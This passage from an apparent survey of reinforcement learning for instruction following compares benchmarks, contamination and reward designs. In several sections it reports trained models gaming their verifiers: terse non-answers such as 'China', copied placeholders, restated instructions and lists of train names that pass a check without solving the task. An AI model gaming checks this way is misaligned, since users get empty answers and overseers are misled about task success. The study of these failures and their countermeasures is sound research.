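In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), Fu, Gu and colleagues tested this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems that each carry one to three constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. They used GRPO to train four base models on ordinary mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. The compliance columns show the share of MathIF prompts on which the model met every constraint, and the accuracy columns show average scores on mathematics benchmarks.

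| Starting model | Compliance, before | Compliance, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 1.21 | 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 13.59 | 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 18.91 | 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 20.68 | 32.61 |

Compliance fell in all four models, but only Qwen2.5 7B's drop was large. It complied on 23 fewer prompts after training, while the other three complied on two, four and eight fewer, which could easily be chance. None of the four had learned to follow instructions in post-training, so their compliance was already low. A small bonus for marking the reasoning as separate from the answer brought Qwen2.5 7B's compliance back to 14.52% but did not help the two Math models.

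Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is part of the problem, because it puts more text between the constraint and the final answer. They continued training a small reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, but math accuracy fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.29% and math accuracy rose to 39.82%. The limits in between gave nearly the same compliance as before training, so the evidence for a trend comes mainly from the shortest and longest limits.

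A test without any further training supports the same explanation. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's compliance from 43.81% to 59.29% of prompts, but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.00% to 63.81%. So the model could follow more of the constraints than it usually did when it was reminded of them close to the answer.

Later experiments with stronger starting models give conflicting results on whether mathematics training hurts compliance. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3 14B Base with GRPO on mathematics alone, and its IFEval score rose from 69.2 to 70.0. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on mathematics problems from the earlier project, and its score fell from 66.2 to 59.6. Their Gemma 3 12B model, which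 was already instruction-tuned, dropped only 1.2 points, from 69.3 to 68.1. The two teams' starting scores for the same Qwen model differ by three points, so their evaluations must differ, and differences in the training runs may also have contributed to the conflicting results.

Both teams found much larger losses from supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions. This lowered the IFEval score to about 42 in Huan and colleagues' experiments, and lowered the two models' scores to 22.0 and 23.9 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Many released reasoning models learned from such solutions, so their poor compliance may come more from imitation than from reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists weaker instruction following as a cost of RLVR, but these controlled runs give that claim only mixed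 support.

Mathematics training also seems to do little harm to instruction following in a model recently trained on constraints. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, mathematics training came right after constraint training, and IFEval scores rose by 1 to 3 points in all three models. IFBench scores fell by 2.3 points in one model and stayed within a point in the other two. The developers attribute most of these changes to variation between evaluations and the choice of checkpoint.

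So rewarding compliance seems to harm answers more reliably than rewarding correct answers harms compliance. The training prompts may explain the difference. In IF-RLVR, every prompt contains a constraint, and a long, complete answer often makes the constraint harder to meet, so the reward can train the model to leave content out. The mathematics prompts in these experiments had no added constraints, so the model never earned more reward by breaking one. A closer counterpart to IF-RLVR would add constraints to the mathematics prompts and reward only the correct answer.

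## Overfitting to the verifiers: tests on constraints not seen in training

IF-RLVR models train on a few dozen constraint types, but users can ask for anything. A model overfits when what it learns in training doesn't carry over to new cases, which can happen here in three ways. The model may learn only the constraint types it trained on. It may learn a type only for the values it trained on, and follow a limit of 30 sentences but not a limit of five. Or it may learn what the verifier accepts instead of what the user meant, and answer a recipe request with four unrepeated words.

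Tests with new constraint types and new values can reveal when a model has learned only the constraints and values it was trained on. But if a program also scores these tests, they can't detect a model that passes the program's checks without doing what the user wanted. A person or a judge model has to read the responses to find that problem.

### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

By 2025, many models scored 80% or more on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. When Pyatkin and colleagues tested leading models on the 58 new constraint types in IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. They conclude that most models had strongly overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. This is plausible, because many developers made training prompts specifically for instruction following, and NVIDIA, for example, built some of its prompts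 from IFEval's list of constraints.

The gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the constraints to be hard. Using only words whose length is a prime number is harder than writing in lowercase, regardless of training. To measure how much of the gap comes from overfitting, we would need a model that follows instructions well but wasn't trained on either set of constraints, and such models are hard to find.

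Their main run on Tülu 3 removed 59% of the model's failures on IFEval, whose constraint types appeared in training, but only 26% of its failures on IFBench, a gain of 19 points. Some skill carried over to new types, but by this measure the improvement was less than half as large. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on IFBench, from 27.0% to 43.0%, when they trained a Qwen2.5 7B model on IFTrain.

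### IFBench scores in late 2026

In late November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led the *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests released models, with a score of 83.3%. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 followed at 82.9%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 prompts five times, under loose scoring, so the 0.4-point lead equals about one prompt.

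Most of the rise came before May. Ai2 (2026), the institute where Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, reported that month that Grok 4.20 had already reached 82.9%. Scores also clustered by developer. The leading Grok models scored 81% to 83%, recent Gemini models 77% to 78%, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 74% to 76%, and the leading Claude models 54% to 59%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability but more than 18 points apart on IFBench. This suggests that a model's IFBench score depends much more on how its developer trained it to treat constraints than on its general ability.

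Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench had not saturated, meaning that its scores could still separate strong models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index "due to saturation", but still tests new models on it. The leading models' scores in May spanned almost 30 points, so "saturation" can't mean that every model was near the top.

The rise to 83% shows that language models can follow most of these constraints, so better training or reasoning could fix whatever caused the low scores of 2025. But the constraints in IFBench are no longer new, since anyone can download the test prompts, the verifiers and the IFTrain types. The higher score therefore doesn't show that models have learned to follow new constraints in general.

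Even the IFTrain types are less distant from the test than the word "unseen" implies. Pyatkin and colleagues divided one taxonomy into training and test constraints, and some of the resulting pairs are close relatives:

| In IFTrain | In IFBench |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in a given position in a given sentence | The same, in nearly identical words |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
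| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy a span of the prompt, counted in characters | Copy a span of the prompt, counted in words |
| Repeat the request without change | Repeat the request with a different first word |

A developer can train on IFTrain alone, report the results honestly and still benefit from this overlap.

Developers can also train on the 58 test types with fresh prompts. Goldstein and colleagues did so openly in one experiment by adding IFBench-style constraints to a training mixture. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's developers checked training data for overlap with benchmarks and found matches for about 15% of IFBench items. Their judge model could count a training example as a match if it needed the same method as the test item and differed only in surface details. A training prompt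 with the same kind of constraint as an IFBench item might therefore qualify, so the figure doesn't mean that the model had seen 15% of the test prompts.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls training on examples similar to a benchmark's "benchmaxxing" and training on the test examples themselves "benchleaking." Changing the test slightly can reveal either. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code changed. The paper doesn't cover IFBench, but a similar test would be easy to design using new constraint types of about the same difficulty. Without such a test, a high IFBench score shows that a model can pass these 58 kinds of check, but not how well it would do on new kinds.

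### Which practice carries over

In controlled training runs, researchers know exactly which constraints a model was trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues ran several, most of them on the preference-trained Tülu 3 8B model.

One set of runs used all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. Training on all of them gave the highest IFEval score, but the number of IFEval types affected the IFBench score much less. This is better evidence of narrow learning than the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, because each benchmark's difficulty stays the same across the runs. Part of a high IFEval score comes from practice on those exact types, which doesn't help much on other types.

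They also tried leaving out one category of IFEval constraints at a time during training. IFEval scores fell the most when length or keywords were left out. Leaving out letter case or output format hardly mattered, and the model still scored 89.65. Before training, the model met 69% of length constraints and 79% of keyword constraints, compared with 83% for case and 94% for format, so training on a category mattered most where the model was weakest. That would happen even if nothing transferred between categories, so the results don't show that case and format skills transfer from other constraints while length skills do not.

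Training on several constraints per prompt also gave better results on IFBench, whose prompts have at most two. This is probably because the model then practices several constraints in each response, in combinations it hasn't seen before.

The gains on IFBench were uneven. These are the results of the main Tülu 3 run for four of the benchmark's categories:

| IFBench category | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
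|---|---|---|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 |

The words category gained most. It had the most room to improve, but it also contains several constraints that closely resemble IFTrain types, including the keyword in a fixed position, the palindromes and a limit on repeated words. Scores for whole categories can't show how much of the gain came from these constraints and how much came from those with no counterpart in training, such as the prime-length rule.

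Another experiment tested whether skills carry over between single-turn and multi-turn prompts. In the multi-turn version of IFBench, the model receives a request and a finished response, then has to rewrite the response to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.7 on this version when trained only on ordinary single-turn prompts, slightly more than the 68.6 it scored when trained only on rewriting. Training only on rewriting helped little on ordinary IFBench prompts, raising the score from 31.3 to 34.7, while single-turn training raised it to 45.9. A model that rewrites existing content practices only the form, which apparently doesn't teach it to produce content and form together. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt gave the best IFBench scores, 54.8 on ordinary prompts and 72.9 on rewriting.

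### New values for familiar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues compared three training ranges for the values in templates such as "at most N sentences": the same range as the test, a wider range that included the test range, and a range that didn't overlap with it. In the non-overlapping case, the sentence limits were 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in testing.

The model trained on constraint values outside IFEval's ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than the models trained on matching or wider ranges. The model trained on wider ranges scored about as well as the one trained on matching ranges, and often better. Developers therefore have good reason to train on wider ranges, since varied values are easy to generate.

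It is less clear that the model had learned to follow only the particular numerical limits used in training. Many ordinary answers are already shorter than 30 sentences, so a model can often meet that limit without trying. When every answer in a GRPO group meets the limit, the constraint provides no training signal. Most answers have to change to meet a limit of five sentences. The model may have done worse on tight limits because loose ones gave it little to learn from, rather than because it had learned the loose ones too narrowly. Training on tight limits and testing on loose ones would help to separate these explanations.

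There is some evidence that preference training generalizes to new values of a constraint. The Llama 2 model that Yuan and colleagues trained on length-limited pairs also obeyed most of the much tighter limits it was tested on, perhaps because every tight limit in its training data affected the preference label.

### Starting from a base model that reasons

The highest IFBench scores in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments came from models with no earlier post-training. They gave three base models a chat template that asks for reasoning before the answer, and then trained them with IF-RLVR. The table compares these models with post-trained models from the same families after IF-RLVR. (For Llama 3.1, the post-trained model is Tülu 3 8B.)

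| Family | IFEval, from post-trained | IFEval, from base | IFBench, from post-trained | IFBench, from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2 | 88.2 | 44.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1 | 87.8 | 45.9 | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 |

In every family, the model trained from base did slightly worse on constraint types seen in training and better on new ones. The OLMo difference on IFBench is only about six prompts, but the other two differences are large enough to take seriously.

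Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the result to reasoning. A model that drafts, counts and corrects before it answers can apply the same method to many constraints, including ones not seen in training. This explanation is sensible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The base models had no earlier preference training to pull them toward long, conventional answers. They were also trained without a KL penalty and could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. A fairer test would give both starting points the same reasoning template and token limit.

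Better transfer to new constraints also didn't mean better answers. The Qwen model in the base column scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

### Passing the check without doing what the user meant

IFBench can't detect a model that has learned only to pass the program's checks, because programs score IFBench too. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 1.7B was asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Before verifier training, it wrote about a dozen short sentences on time dilation, mass and the speed of light. After training, it wrote a one-sentence definition and added, "Every sentence ends with an emoji," repeating the instruction as though it were part of the explanation.

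Yoon and colleagues took their nine broader measures from FollowBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF, which has expert-written criteria for requests with several requirements. They compared five model configurations before and after IF-RLVR on each measure, and the trained model did better in only 14 of the 45 comparisons.

| Benchmark | Measure | Configurations that improved, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
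| AdvancedIF | Responses that meet every criterion | 2 |
| AdvancedIF | Share of criteria met | 2 |
| FollowBench | Responses that meet every constraint | 1 |
| FollowBench | Share of constraints met | 3 |
| FollowBench | Difficulty levels passed in a row | 2 |
| ComplexBench | Lexical (word usage) | 0 |
| ComplexBench | Semantic (meaning) | 0 |
| ComplexBench | Utility | 0 |
| ComplexBench | Format | 4 |

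Format is the measure closest to the training constraints, and the only one on which most configurations clearly improved. Many of the other changes are small. Excluding every change smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model leaves 7 gains and 24 losses. The comparisons aren't independent, since several measures come from the same responses, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it.

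The most surprising result is that the lexical score, which covers ComplexBench's questions about word usage, fell in all five configurations, by about 4 points on average. IFEval and IFTrain contain many constraints on words, including required keywords, banned keywords and limits on repetition, so practice on them should have raised the score if it had taught general control over word choice. In ordinary instructions, a requirement about wording usually depends on what the text is supposed to say, which a keyword counter doesn't test.

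Most of these scores fell, whereas a simple failure to generalize would have left them roughly unchanged. The models must therefore have learned habits that hurt on other tasks, and the obvious candidate is writing too little. Models trained on the same prompts with a reward that also depended on content beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, so the prompts again don't explain the drop.

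Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. The IFTrain run raised their Qwen model's IFBench score by 16 points but lowered its score from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF and from 32.4% to 31.6% on ComplexBench. Drops this small could be noise, but the large gain on IFBench clearly didn't carry over to either benchmark. The median response to held-out prompts also shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. Some high-scoring training responses contained only the required words. The reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 by step 180, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed these problems.

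### What a stricter verifier can fix

The experiments so far add content to the reward. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) changes only how strictly the verifier checks answers. Its tasks are logic puzzles about trains, so the results apply to constraints on form only by analogy. The model reads descriptions of several trains, some labeled eastbound and some westbound, and has to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". An ordinary verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right labels. A model can pass this check without finding a rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

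The stricter verifier gives every train and car a new name and applies the model's answer again, so a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, differing only in the verifier. The copy trained on the ordinary verifier kept gaining reward after about step 250, but its score on the stricter verifier leveled off. By the end, the reward and the score were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained on the stricter verifier showed almost no gap.

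Training on a weak verifier doesn't always have this effect, or may take a while to have it. Among released models, Olmo 3 32B used no such shortcuts on 1,000 puzzles. Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, used them on 13. GPT-5 nano used them on 368, though Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained it.

Renaming things works for the train puzzle because a program can test the answer in both versions, but it would not be enough for constraints on form. Developers can make a form verifier stricter and close loopholes in how it counts words or sentences, but without access to the request, it still can't check whether the response answers it.

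## Training experiments that reward content and constraints together

Several teams have added a second signal to the verifier reward, one that depends on the request. It can come from a reward model, a judge, the original model's own probabilities or a written list of requirements.

### A bonus above a reward-model threshold

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the verifier reward $V$ and adjusted it with the score $S$ from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter reward model:

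$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold is 7 because that is close to the reward model's average score. For the tiramisu prompt, the page-long recipe gets 0 because it repeats words, and the four-word non-answer presumably gets 0.5. The 27-word recipe gets 2 if the reward model scores it above 7, and otherwise it also gets 0.5.

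When a prompt has several constraints, $V$ is the number the response meets, so clearing the threshold adds as much to the reward as meeting one and a half constraints. A good answer that meets one constraint (2.0) scores higher than a poor answer that meets two (1.5) but lower than a poor answer that meets three (2.5).

The table compares the result with the verifier-only run from the same preference-trained Tülu 3 model.

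| Benchmark | Before training | Verifier reward only | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

The threshold prevented most of the drop in general answer quality, but the model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of that shortfall may come from less training, since this run used 8 responses per prompt for 1,100 steps, while Pyatkin and colleagues' standard setup uses 16 responses per prompt for about 2,000 steps.

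A fixed cutoff also works poorly with reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a 7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 7 on another. If every compliant response to a prompt falls on the same side of the cutoff, the reward model doesn't help choose between them. A bias in the reward model, such as a preference for length, could also push the 27-word recipe below the cutoff.

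### An intent check that every response must pass

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, made the content signal a condition instead of a bonus:

$$R = V_T \wedge V_H$$

$V_H$ is 1 only if the response passes every script and every criterion that a judge model checks, such as writing style. $V_T$, the intent check, is 1 only if the judge model classifies the response as doing what the user wanted. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the reward is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which means the four-word tiramisu answer gets 0.

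In the earlier three-response example, with $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal policy for this joint reward gives 39% full answers that break the constraint, 9% thin compliant answers and 53% full compliant answers. With the sum of the two rewards, the shares were 32%, 24% and 44%, respectively. As the penalty shrinks, the optimum for the joint reward approaches 100% full compliant answers, whereas the optimum for the verifier alone still has nine thin answers for every full one.

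However, this reward gives no partial credit. A good answer that meets four of five constraints gets 0, the same as an empty response, and a group in which every response gets 0 provides no training signal for GRPO. Guo and colleagues deal with this by selecting prompts. One language model adds constraints to an instruction until another model's pass rate falls within a set range, and starts again if the prompt becomes too hard or contradictory. This produced 3,625 training prompts. Without the filter for overly hard prompts, the final IFEval score was 4.62 points lower.

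Training with a 32-billion-parameter judge raised Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from 72.64 to 83.73 on IFEval and from 52.01 to 56.08 on FollowBench. The model's average score on 12 general benchmarks barely changed. Removing the intent check raised the IFEval score to 90.0, but the model also exploited the verifiers much more often.

Guo and colleagues measured that exploitation with trap prompts, which they call trip wires. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in those brackets as the pattern. A model can pass the script by copying the pattern without writing a title. A program looks for four such tricks: copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the model uses at least one of them. The traps don't affect the reward, so training gives the model no incentive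 to avoid these tricks in favor of others.

Guo and colleagues report that the intent check cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the scripts alone supplied the reward, the rate peaked at 65.74% during training. A KL penalty without the intent check did not prevent the hacking. But the traps detect only known tricks. A one-word answer such as "config" would match none of the four patterns, so a low hack rate doesn't show that the answers are complete.

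The judge also has to be good enough. When Qwen2.5 7B judged its own responses, hacking still fell and its IFEval score reached 81.89, but its average on general benchmarks dropped from 66.95 to 64.70.

### Likelihood within limits

Yoon and colleagues wanted a content signal that needs no judge or reward model. Their Bayesian account says that verifier rewards omit the probability of the response given the request alone. To estimate it, they remove the constraint from the prompt and compute the average log-probability per token under the original model:

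$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request without the constraint, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

Yoon and colleagues rewarded this quantity directly when training Qwen3 1.7B, adding $0.1\,e^{\ell(y)}$ to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint. This run produced the long, repetitive answers, which averaged 1,677 tokens. Repetition raises the bonus because a language model assigns a probability close to 1 to the next word of a repeated phrase. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a response have an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model then repeats a phrase for 180 tokens that average −0.02. The average for the whole response rises to about −0.17, and the bonus nearly quadruples, although the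 repeated text adds no content. In the trained model's responses, only 17.7% of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

CALIF, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, therefore rewards likelihood only within limits. Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and one to the request alone. The log-probabilities of these two responses, both computed without the constraint, give a lower bound $\ell_0$ and an upper bound $\ell_1$. If $r$ is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is

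$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Below the lower bound, the response looks less like an answer to the request than what the model wrote before training, so it gets only the verifier reward. Above the upper bound, it is more predictable than the model's ordinary answer, which suggests repetition, and it gets nothing. (If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, no response can earn the bonus.)

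Removing either bound from the Qwen3 1.7B run shows what it does:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
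| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, terse answers also get the bonus, and the result is about the same as with the verifier alone. Removing the upper bound makes responses longer and worse, though less so than the direct bonus does.

Across the five model configurations, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged (4.51 before training, 4.59 after). Training with the verifier alone raised satisfaction to 44.93% but lowered quality to 2.96. When a judge compared responses from the two trained versions, it preferred CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the verifier-only model's in 222, with the rest tied.

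On prompts where the model newly passed the verifier, quality fell by 0.28 points under CALIF and by 2.05 points under the verifier alone. For the request about preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, the CALIF model put "!?!?" before each term and then defined the term.

#### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

A simpler remedy would be to keep the verifier reward and penalize the model more for moving away from its starting point. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 1.7B with seven values of the penalty weight $\beta$, from 0 to 0.05. Quality recovered as $\beta$ grew, but when it returned to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, less than a percentage point above its starting value. CALIF reached 28.78% at about the same quality.

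The KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior on the full prompt, where it usually failed, so the penalty discourages good compliant answers as well as bad ones. CALIF instead bounds how well the response fits the request, which leaves the model freer to change the response's form. CALIF also largely preserved quality without a KL penalty.

CALIF's lower compliance is somewhat surprising given how small its bonus is. Training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, twice the bonus. Below the upper bound, a response that meets one more constraint always gets the higher reward. The reward therefore doesn't favor sacrificing a constraint for content, and the lower compliance probably comes from the training dynamics. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. If eight responses meet the same number of constraints and four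 earn the bonus, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, however small the bonus is. Yoon and colleagues found that even a bonus of 0.001 preserved quality.

CALIF also has weaknesses. It assumes that the original model already answers the request well, and it would give no reward to a compliant answer that is better than the original but also more predictable. It also uses likelihood as an indirect measure of content. The 27-word tiramisu recipe leaves out most of the small words that make text predictable, so it might well fall below the lower bound and earn the same reward as the four-word answer.

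Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the likelihood test with a judge, giving the same 0.1 bonus to responses that a 30-billion-parameter model scored above its average. For Tülu 3 8B, the judge reward led to higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89% against 29.78%). The quality comparison is biased toward the judge reward, because training and evaluation used the same judging instructions. CALIF also takes less compute, since it needs two reference responses per prompt, prepared in advance, and at most one extra pass through the original model for each new response.

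### Content requirements in the reward

Goldstein and colleagues included content requirements in the list of things to check, rather than adding a general quality signal. Each prompt in LIFT-Train, their training set of 34,258 examples, asks for a document on a given topic. They used the same process to produce LIFT-Bench, the matching test set. One LIFT-Bench prompt, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, requires a section to trace the tournament's origins and discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Programs check the language and how many times the word appears, and a judge model checks the content.

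Most prompts include an outline and attach each constraint to one of its sections. The reward is

$$R = 0.1 \times \text{outline score} + 0.9 \times \text{average of all other checks}$$

Under the formula, a document with correct formatting but no meaningful content can earn more than Goldstein and colleagues suggest. They write that it earns almost nothing, but both kinds of check count in the second average, so if a prompt has as many form checks as content checks, passing only the form checks earns close to half the reward. A model can always earn more by adding the content, which is not true when the verifier checks form alone.

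They trained Qwen2.5 7B for 180 GRPO steps on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved the benchmark built to match it. LIFT-Train raised scores by 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench, gains too small to show that it helped. It also did almost nothing to help the model follow IFBench's constraints.

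The responses themselves differ more clearly. Under IFTrain, the median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 and then 18, while under LIFT-Train it stayed between 389 and 533.5. By step 390, 38% of the IFTrain model's responses on held-out prompts scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, compared with none of the LIFT-Train model's. For example, the IFTrain model received the full reward for answering "China" to a prompt that asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times.

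The two training sets differ in more than the reward, though. LIFT-Train asks for documents on topics from a list of important Wikipedia articles, while IFTrain's prompts are varied requests to a chatbot. Goldstein and colleagues partly controlled for this with a version of LIFT-Train that has no outlines and states its constraints the way IFEval does. Length didn't collapse with that version either, but the topics still differed. IFTrain also includes limits on repetition that a short answer meets easily, while many of LIFT-Train's checks, such as a minimum keyword count, are no easier to meet with a short answer. Adding content requirements to the original IFTrain prompts would test the effect of the reward more cleanly.

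The content checks also depend on a fairly lenient judge. In a sample of 305 cases, human annotators rejected 78 responses, and the judge accepted 45 of those. When it had to assess one requirement against the entire document, it accepted 68 of the 78. A model under strong training pressure could learn to write text that satisfies the judge but not a person.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. It can cover tone, content and unstated expectations as well as form, so it removes much of the distinction between the request and its constraints.

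*VerIF* uses a simple version with two verdicts. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks everything else. Each verdict is 1 only if the response meets all the constraints of that kind, and the reward is the average of the two verdicts. A response that passes only the code check earns half the reward. The table shows results for the supervised Tülu 3 8B model after training with different parts of this reward. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, many of which code can't check.

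| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge on its own constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Judge on all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Code and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |

Training with code checks alone lowered the CFBench score and gave the smallest gain on IFEval, even though code can check every IFEval constraint. Code could not check about 78% of the constraints in the training data, so the code-only model had much less to learn from.

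The combined reward also raised this model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, while the score of a second model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. *VerIF*'s method of building prompts may help protect quality. A language model lists most of the constraints that an existing response already satisfies, so at least one ordinary answer is compatible with them. IFTrain combines constraints at random, which does not guarantee that such an answer exists. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score also started so low that it had little room to fall.

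Running QwQ-32B as the judge on eight GPUs took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate it needed one GPU and 120 seconds, but the model trained with the smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ-32B.

Other projects start from rubrics that people write. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write rubrics in the style of expert examples and another to judge responses against those rubrics. They also added criteria meant to prevent reward hacking. Training on this reward raised the score of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than the others in this section, by 6.7 points on their own benchmark. They found that a judge trained on human verdicts worked better than an existing model prompted to judge.

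In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria for each of the 1,000 training prompts. The main part of the reward is the share of required criteria that a response meets, and separate terms cover optional criteria and penalties. Training a 4-billion-parameter model this way raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts by 15.5 points, its AdvancedIF score by 8.4 points and its MultiChallenge score by 10.1 points.

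Writing criteria that a judge applies correctly takes work. One judge marked a poem as breaking a rule against alliteration because it contained "his heart". To catch such errors, the experts grade a sample response by hand and compare their verdict with the judge's. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's changes too. They also write criteria for what the user evidently wants. For example, a beginner's vocabulary list should fail if the user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing a Spanish economics article.

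The transfer to AdvancedIF is encouraging, but it isn't fully independent evidence. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which also supplied the prompts and rubrics for He and colleagues, so training may have partly taught the model what that company's experts tend to ask for. A gain over the starting model also doesn't show how much better rubrics are than form verifiers on the same prompts.

### What GRPO does to a sum of rewards

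Most of these methods add the rewards together and then rescale the total with GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this rescaling loses information, for example when two responses to a prompt can each earn one point for meeting the constraint and one for answering the request.

- If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71.
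- If one response earns nothing and the other earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71.

(These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier GRPO example.) GRPO thus pushes the model as hard toward a response that meets the constraints without answering on one prompt as toward a full answer that meets them on another. Within a single group, it still ranks a total reward of 2 above a total reward of 1.

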